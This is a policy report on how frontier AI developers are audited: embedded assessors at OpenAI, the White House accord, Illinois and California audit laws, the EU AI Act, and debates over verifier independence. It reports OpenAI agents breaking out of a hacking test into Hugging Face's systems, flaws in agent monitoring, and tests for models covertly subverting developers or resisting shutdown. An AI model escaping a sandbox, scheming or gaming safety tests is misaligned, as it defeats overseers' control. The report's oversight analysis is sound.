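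The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to make such differences visible. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At that level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. If a company says its chatbot can't help an amateur rob a bank, for example, the auditor might test the chatbot thoroughly but take the company's word that no stronger version is running internally.

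AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The bank auditor would ask to see the stronger version, read the records of how staff used it and interview the people who decided that this use was safe. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the leading few to reach AAL-2 soon.

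AAL-3 and AAL-4 require more evidence and rely on fewer assumptions. At AAL-4 the auditor must be able to rule out significant deception by the company. That would include forged records, which fooled Price Waterhouse at McKesson & Robbins, and perhaps a model the company had hidden altogether. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is feasible yet, and want developers, governments and philanthropists to pay for the research needed to make them feasible.

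An AAL describes how much an auditor saw, so readers can use it to compare the depth of two audits. It doesn't specify which tests the auditor ran or what score counted as a pass. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave much of this to the auditor, so two AAL-2 audits of the same company could reach different conclusions.

The paper proposes safeguards but doesn't settle on a replacement for auditee-pays, the arrangement in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues say other ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently.

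They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialities, and small groups could form consortia to cover subjects that none of them could cover alone. That would suit the present evaluators better than requiring every auditor to do everything, because most of them specialise.

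The paper's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce, UL Solutions and the AI insurer AIUC, all of which could gain work from its recommendations. According to the paper, neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it. Few people outside these organisations know enough to write such a proposal, and accountants wrote the first auditing standards for the same reason.

### Work inside the developers

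In 2026 METR began to examine companies as well as models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer. The developers then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not anyone has released a new model.

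METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then tried working inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the terms. Each group sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

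The evaluators found several vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. The exercise was plainly useful to OpenAI, but it gave outsiders much less information for deciding whether to trust the monitoring.

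The other review that summer followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. They at first had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

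Mother Jones concludes that this was hardly a complete study. But the researchers published its limits themselves, which the auditors of New York's hiring software often failed to do. More days on site would have helped, although part of the difficulty was technical. Greenblatt said the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

### September's promises

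On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for control over the speed of AI development. The essay's first proposed step was to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its non-public systems. Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day.

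Employee-like access matters because some claims can't be checked from outside. John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. The model might be safe, or the developer might have trained it on that kind of test. Steidley argues in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only someone who can look through the training data can tell. Evaluators who arrive just before a launch also miss what the developer does with a model in the preceding months.

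Within about a month, four organisations published proposals for how embedded assessment should work. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published the first, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, on 21 September. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. Assessors would cover at least the alignment of models (whether they do what their developers intend), the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the security controls on those agents. Four of the paper's eight co-authors had also worked on the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which suggests that few people are writing the rules.

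The next day, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal in computer security, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news appears.

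Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that the developer state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. This gives both sides a clear definition of what is being tested, which most AI audits lack. But evaluators may miss a danger that no claim mentions. In the EU's platform audits, FTI Consulting's most useful criticism of X concerned risks that X had never considered.

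In October, METR proposed a way to find the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. It said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

The four documents agree on many points, including that evaluators should look inside the company and publish what they find. But they are proposals for how evaluators should work, not agreed methods like a boiler test.

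OpenAI meanwhile dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, does not give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, so it does not establish whether they were related to the assessments. Dismissed employees may have a grievance, but Korbak knew better than most people what the earlier evaluators had been allowed to see.

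### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It linked them to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which it had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also points to pressure from the summer's incidents and from California, which sued the company that week.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may see | What it may publish |
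|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions), related data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with an account of their limits |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds |
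| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | – | Checkpoints, records of the model's work and monitoring records from that run | – |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests | – | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | – |

The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), ITPro, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's announcement at length. A dash marks a term missing from these sources. NPR adds that assessors in general may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. METR had only a preliminary agreement for its second assessment.

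Apollo published its terms in the most detail. It will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control and that the models have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may not withhold information merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

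OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who wasn't on the list but wanted to report that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week might well decide to say nothing, because the company would know about the conversation first.

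Apollo could publish the same account from an approved employee only if OpenAI confirmed it in a formal statement or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the monitoring logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

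Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer pilot. A developer gains less by removing a finding if readers know that it is missing. Suppose a quarter of an evaluator's findings are bad for the developer, and the developer has grounds to remove 60 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the others. Of every 100 findings, 15 bad ones and 15 others disappear. Readers who know that a finding is missing should put the chance that it is bad at 50 per cent, up from 25. Readers who don't know will take the remaining findings for the whole set, in which only one in seven is bad (10 of 70). These rates are invented, but the same argument applies to unpublished credit ratings.

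Time may limit the assessors as much as access does. If a model does something alarming once in 10,000 recorded tasks, an evaluator would need to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about five months for six people. Apollo's six people have four months for all their questions, so they will probably have to let AI do much of the reading, with the faults that Greenblatt described. The calculation doesn't hold if the developer selects the records.

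Goodfire's agreement differs from the others because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz says it looks much like contract work. In the terms used for other audits, it is closer to consulting than to assurance, because the people meant to rely on the findings work for the company being audited. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. A company with these ties can do honest technical work for OpenAI, but an accounting firm with similar ties to a client could not sign that client's audit.

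Apollo's independence is also open to question. It now has to assess whether OpenAI's training and safeguards work, but it earlier worked with OpenAI on testing the training methods meant to prevent scheming, and its website advertises a monitoring product called Watcher. The EU's rules for platform audits exclude firms that sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. A similar rule for AI would need to specify whether joint research counts, and a strict version might leave very few eligible people who understand the subject. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, does include protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

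The accounts of the November agreements don't say who is paying. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer payment to every evaluator. METR can refuse more easily than most, since it reportedly received about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in 2024. That much money would give it one less reason to please a developer, but it would still need the developer's permission for access. In Gujarat, a plant had to accept the auditor that researchers assigned to it, whereas OpenAI can decline to renew METR's access for any reason. METR would then lose the material it needs for this part of its work.

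### "No standards"

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns so that best practices can develop. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The lack of standards doesn't explain all the limits. Altman had promised employee-like access without waiting for a standard. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor might learn from those messages that staff had doubts about a test before the company declared it a success. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI acknowledged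 in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI has good reasons for some of these limits. The same few groups work with several rival developers, and Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Unlike ordinary employees, METR's staff may see unreleased models from several companies. Slack messages also contain personnel matters and plans unrelated to safety. But an assessor could read them on OpenAI's devices, as METR and Redwood read its code in the summer, without taking copies away.

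Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but should also say plainly that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right for November. By December, Apollo was complaining. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result, and Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's. The article is brief and gives little of OpenAI's side, but its account is consistent with the terms Apollo published.

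Anthropic made the first pledge but appears to have been slower to carry it out. TecnoAndroid wrote in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first developer to put the idea into practice. OpenAI's critics can therefore compare its contracts with Anthropic's pledge, but not yet with another company's contracts.

### Who will write the standard

On a hopeful reading, these early contracts will grow into a standard. Hartford's inspectors worked for more than twenty years before the company wrote down its boiler rules, and Underwriters Laboratories tested products for nine years before it published a standard. Publication terms have already improved. In 2025 an evaluator could not freely describe its contract, and in the summer of 2026 METR and Redwood could not reveal redactions. Apollo can now do both. Evaluators will also have learned which specific records to request from the next developer.

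The other reading is that developers are setting the terms. OpenAI published its principles nearly eight weeks before it signed with any of the four assessors, and it chose the assessors, the models and most of the people they meet. It gave each assessor different terms and a different question. This is a sensible way to cover more ground, but no two assessors' verdicts will be comparable, so outsiders won't be able to spot an unreliable test by seeing testers disagree. If other developers copy the arrangement, auditors may come to accept approved lists of employees as normal, much as the accounting firms' advice to stay silent during investigations became normal in Europe.

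The evidence so far supports the first reading on publication and the second on access. The boiler precedent is also weaker than it looks. Hartford could refuse to insure a boiler it had not inspected properly, and it paid if a boiler it had insured burst. METR and Apollo can refuse to sign a report, but that does not stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model, and they lose no money if their conclusion is wrong.

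The scarcity of these evaluators gives them some bargaining power. METR and Apollo have appeared on OpenAI's lists of testers since 2024, and a developer that lost both would have trouble finding replacements that other researchers trust. Apollo used this power when it insisted on the right to describe its limits, which it calls an essential part of the agreement. Evaluators would have less power if a new group with less of a reputation to protect offered to work on the developer's terms, or if they feared that a rival would accept terms they had refused. Agreeing on minimum terms before the next round of contracts would help with both problems, and evaluators could do this without first settling how to test a model for deception.

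## Laws and pledges that call for auditors before standards

OpenAI set the terms on which outside assessors examine its models, and it can decline to renew them. Governments could make outside checks harder to avoid. An audit rule must require companies to be audited, provide a way to decide who may do the audits, and include a method. The White House, Illinois and California have called for auditors, or set rules for them, without including a method. The European Union, by contrast, postponed its audit requirement because the standards were late.

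| | Duty to have an outside check | Who may do it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Whoever the company hires | Companies to discuss, no date |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual, from 2028 | A third party the developer hires | "Generally accepted" standards |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No general duty | Verifiers who meet state criteria due by January 2028; registered auditors from January 2029 | Auditors bring their own, or use industry standards where these exist |
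| EU AI Act | Some high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Bodies that national authorities designate | European standards, originally due in April 2025 |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of checks. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

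The accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method or appoint a common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

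On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). An auditor may therefore be in place a month before a company has set the minimum standards its controls must meet.

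These will be the companies' standards for their own controls, which are different from auditing standards. One company might require every AI agent in training to run behind a monitor that raises an alarm within a minute if the agent contacts an outside server, while another might allow the monitor an hour. An auditing standard would specify how to test the monitor, including how many escapes to stage and how many the monitor may miss. Without one, an auditor who stages ten escapes and another who stages a hundred could both report that they had tested the control.

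The lack of any deadline for an auditing standard matters more than the month between the two deadlines. An audit of a company's controls takes longer than a month, and an auditor that arrives early can point out gaps in the draft controls. But an auditor that helps write the controls would later have to judge its own advice.

The design resembles the American rules on company accounts. In 2002 Congress required management, and the outside auditor at larger companies, to report on the internal controls that keep the accounts accurate. A group of accounting bodies had already published a widely used framework for these controls in 1992. The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors, issued its standard for auditing the controls in 2004, months before the first large companies had to comply. The accord's signatories have neither a comparable framework nor a comparable auditing standard, and OpenAI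 has already linked the assessors it chose in November to the accord.

### Illinois: audits against the developer's own plan

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which from 2028 requires developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these terms in *SB 813* (2026), its staff analysis of a Californian bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315.

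The developer must write, publish, follow and update each year a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, including risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. The developer therefore writes much of what the auditor checks. If one company promises to delay a model that helps amateurs with more than one in ten steps towards making a virus, and another sets its limit at five in ten, both can pass by keeping their promises. SOC 2 reports on business software work in much the same way.

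The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the plan. A determined auditor could therefore criticise a weak plan. The law entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, which is more than OpenAI promised its assessors in November.

The law requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants had to use almost the same phrase for seven years before their profession approved a written set of standards. No comparable set exists for AI. An accounting firm could cite its profession's general rules on planning work and gathering evidence, as the firms that audit large platforms in Europe did, but those rules don't include a test for dangerous models. Accounting firms may therefore find it easier than research groups to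 show that they have followed the law.

SB 315 requires each audit report to describe the methodology and the information the auditor reviewed, list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can obtain the reports, while the public gets a high-level summary. State officials could compare reports to learn which methods differ and ask why. If the summaries leave out the methodology, outside researchers will not be able to make this comparison.

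People disagree about whether a legal duty makes audits better. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models as a performance for the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in effect that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Both effects are plausible. A developer that would never have hired an auditor may now get a shallow audit, and one that already invited auditors may start doing only what the law requires.

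### California: who may audit

California legislators repeatedly tried to require independent audits of AI systems before standards were agreed. They wrote the requirement into bills on advanced models, health care and companion chatbots, then removed it before the bills passed or stalled. By July 2026 the state had enacted no bill that required such audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

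The committee's staff found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. The groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct for auditors, and the resources for complex audits. They represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they had a reason to stress the problems, but their description was accurate. Waiting for the field to mature is also a problem, because few people will train as auditors if nobody has to hire them.

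On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors. AB 1405 sets up a public register, and SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors the state recognises as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit that a bank requests before buying a chatbot would probably fall outside it. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must tell the state which laws it audits under, disclose any accreditation it holds and submit its standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

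Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor of hiring software could reasonably say that none are available for its tests and use its own. The legislature added those words while considering the bill. An earlier draft required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for a third party to check them against industry standards. Under the final version, auditors instead cite any standards they used and may redact trade secrets. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2029.

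The law is stricter about conduct. An auditor may not have a financial or business tie likely to impair its independence, and it may not evaluate a system or control that it helped to build. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it, and people who worked on the audited subject at the company must wait 12 months before joining an audit of it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final report must state what the auditor did not assess and any serious gaps in access or evidence. Such a requirement would have helped readers of some bias audits in New York, who could not tell whose applicants the figures covered.

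Accountants have an easier way to comply with AB 1405. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own rules is treated as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which already licenses accountants. This spares accountants from following two overlapping sets of rules, and their independence rules are more detailed than any that AI auditors have. But the profession's rules barely cover AI testing, and a small research group will have to develop its compliance procedures from scratch.

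### Who will write California's criteria

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ competent staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

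These criteria will describe the verifier, while applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. Suppose one applicant would test a tutoring chatbot with 2,000 scripted conversations, while another would ask twenty teachers to use it for a month. The agency could approve both applicants, and the same chatbot might pass one test and fail the other. This may be a reasonable way to find out which method works, as long as somebody compares them. Each IVO must send the state a yearly summary of its standards and methods, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it. If the agency takes until its deadline to write the criteria, nobody will be able to compare these summaries before 2029.

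The legislature considered having the state write the standards for AI. In the version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, a seven-member commission would have written a minimum standard for meeting state law and an advanced one for companies that wanted to show they did more. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet, a trade group, worried that California's standards would conflict with those of other states. The legislature dropped the commission, so neither law includes a plan for a common pass mark.

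SB 813 also does not require any company to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, evidence of an audit that follows a standard identified under the law will be relevant but will not settle the case. A company might still pay an IVO to impress customers or insurers, and a later law could require companies to hire one.

Newsom had also asked his expert group on AI audits whether developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new laws. According to Varona (2026), they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight requirements for developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The legislature has not yet acted on them.

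### The European Union makes the duty wait

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses a system that European regulators developed for products such as lifts and medical devices. The law sets general requirements, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, turn them into detailed technical standards. A company that follows these "harmonised standards" is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The maker can check some products itself, but for others it must pay a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law.

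The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes software for hiring, lending and school admissions as well as AI inside regulated products. Companies that sell hiring or lending software may check it themselves. Notified bodies mainly check AI in products that already needed their review, such as many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

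Under the EU AI Act, a company with a high-risk face recognition system can either check the system itself or hire an outside auditor, called a notified body, if it has followed the harmonised standards in full. If there are no such standards, it must hire a notified body, which then has to decide without a common test whether the system has what the Act calls "an appropriate level of accuracy". The lawmakers treated an outside auditor's judgement as a substitute for the standard, although auditors are most likely to reach inconsistent verdicts when they have no standard to apply.

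The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that date. Member states could designate notified bodies under the Act from August 2025, so the EU too was ready to appoint auditors before it had a method. The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. It postponed duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

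Waiting spares companies from paying for checks that the eventual standards might make worthless. It also keeps early auditors' habits from becoming the accepted practice, as happened when accounting firms audited large platforms. But it leaves the people the duties would have protected with less protection. A European job applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 will have other legal protection, but the Act will not have required the developer to test its data and keep records.

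Postponing duties because standards are late can also encourage more delay, since companies supply many of the experts who write European standards and some of those companies would prefer the duties to start later. The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with the two new dates as the latest possible. The final law fixed the dates, so slow work on a standard will no longer postpone a duty. The standards may be late again and the duties may start without them, but the Commission can write its own technical specifications as a fallback.

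A standard does not guarantee a good check, either. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the company PIP had filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system for years.

### Should private verifiers compete?

The idea behind California's IVOs goes back at least to a 2023 paper in which Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". Governments would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to bring them about. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's targets.

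For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum number of injuries per million miles. One private regulator might inspect the software every week, and another might put its own sensors in the cars. The government would not need to understand either method, because it could count the injuries and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks of AI, sponsored SB 813. Under the 2025 version of the bill, companies could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This presumption would have made a certificate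 valuable even if the certifier was lax. If a developer faced a one-in-ten chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, and the presumption halved that chance, the certificate would be worth $25 million to it.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl objects that verifiers who compete for clients will do only the minimum the government requires and win business by being quick and cheap. He compares them to the credit rating agencies, which also had official recognition. The penalties for their inflated ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. He also points out that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

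A distant penalty can be too small in today's money to deter a verifier from leniency. Suppose leniency brings a verifier an extra $1 million a year for ten years, after which there is a one-in-five chance of a disaster that costs it $10 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the extra income is worth $6.1 million today and the expected penalty less than $0.8 million. The penalty would have to be about $80 million to make leniency unprofitable, which is probably more than a small research group could ever pay.

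Scholl notes that Fathom's verifiers could only withhold approval, and so would lose income by being strict. Hadfield and Clark's version partly solves this problem, because their private regulators could penalise a client without dropping it. Scholl also doubts that buyers will demand stricter checks. Homeowners want a strict fire inspector because a fire would burn their own house, but the buyer of an AI system may not bear most of the harm it does, and might see a lightly checked system as one with more features.

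Fathom has not answered Scholl by name. Its essay *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* accepts much of the problem and proposes institutions to contain it: a code of conduct on independence, standards of practice, accreditation for firms and individuals, and clear rules on who is liable when an approved system causes harm. Patrick Sullivan, of the audit firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that people will always suspect an auditor paid by the client, and that accreditors should therefore oversee the audit firms and make sure they all follow the same rules.

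Accreditation would help buyers avoid incompetent auditors. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Lenient auditors are harder to catch, because an accreditor needs a way to show that a particular verdict was wrong. Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, also interviewed by Fathom, said that she helps clients define a good result "a hundred percent of the time" because there are no clear standards. That may be harmless when an insurer wants to know whether the AI it has bought handles claims properly. But when a developer seeks approval for its own product, it is helping to set the standard that product must meet.

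The main disagreement is about what the government can measure. Hadfield and Clark's argument works well for self-driving cars, because regulators could soon see that a lenient firm's clients were crashing more often. For the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon, there may be no injuries to count for years and then a great many at once. A government could set a target for that risk, but it would need an agreed test to find out whether anyone had met it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

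California has not tested either side's view, because the enacted SB 813 includes no targets, no shield from lawsuits and no duty to hire a verifier. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan. A federal centre would license IVOs and write their standards of practice, and large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The centre could revoke a licence and refer cases to the attorney general. Trump opposes such legislation and Congress was at an impasse in September, according to Duball.

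### What the rules do about auditor shopping

The EU has the strongest protection against auditor shopping. Under the AI Act's own procedure, a company can choose which notified body to apply to, but it must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another. A notified body that refuses or withdraws an approval must tell the other notified bodies. These rules stop a company from collecting several formal decisions and showing the authorities the best one, though it can still approach several bodies informally before applying, and it pays the one it chooses.

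California lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. An IVO that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company. The register will list the auditors but not the companies they have audited, and AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the client, not to the state or the public. A company that dislikes one report could therefore commission another, and the state would have no list of audits showing that the first took place.

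In Illinois, officials can obtain the audit reports, so they could see if a developer changed auditors after a bad year. But the developer picks the auditor, and SB 315 relies mainly on disclosure of conflicts of interest. The accord also lets each company choose its auditor, and it does not require companies to publish anything. The board committee is a modest safeguard, since independent directors may be more willing than managers to hear bad news.

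None of these rules addresses the pressure that Bauer-Kahan described to Jefferson Public Radio. Evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Such an evaluator may soften a report without any threat from the developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding. But a pool would solve the problem of access only if somebody other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

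### What the rules do about the shortage of auditors

The accord made the shortage worse by giving six companies the same four weeks to hire. Apollo assigned six people to examine a small part of OpenAI's work. If each of the six signatories wanted four teams of that size, they would need 144 people who understand advanced models and have no disqualifying ties to the company they audit. The large accounting firms have enough staff to supply auditors by the end of December, but few of them have tested an AI model for deception. The accord's wording would allow such a firm to examine the paperwork around a company's controls and leave the testing of models to others.

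Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, but its revenue threshold limits the duty to perhaps a dozen large developers, too few to support many audit firms. A new firm would have to invest in specialists without knowing whether any of those developers would hire it.

California is trying to attract auditors by offering official recognition. Universities and nonprofits can apply to become IVOs, and the state must let one audit serve several purposes where practicable, so that auditors don't repeat work. The registration fee for AB 1405 may not exceed the cost of running the scheme. These measures make it cheaper to enter the market, but they do not create clients. AB 1405 also requires each audit team as a whole to have all the expertise that the subject needs. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues write in their guidelines that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental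 health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Small specialist firms would have to work together to assemble such a team, while a large firm could find most of those people on its own staff.

The EU has faced a shortage of auditors before. Its stricter rules for medical devices took effect in 2021, but there were too few notified bodies, the organisations that check devices, to reassess all existing products in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Some of these bodies will also check the AI inside medical devices, so the same staff face both sets of deadlines. Under a voluntary EU code of practice from 2025, companies with the most capable general-purpose models should use independent outside evaluators, unless they searched early and could not find qualified ones.
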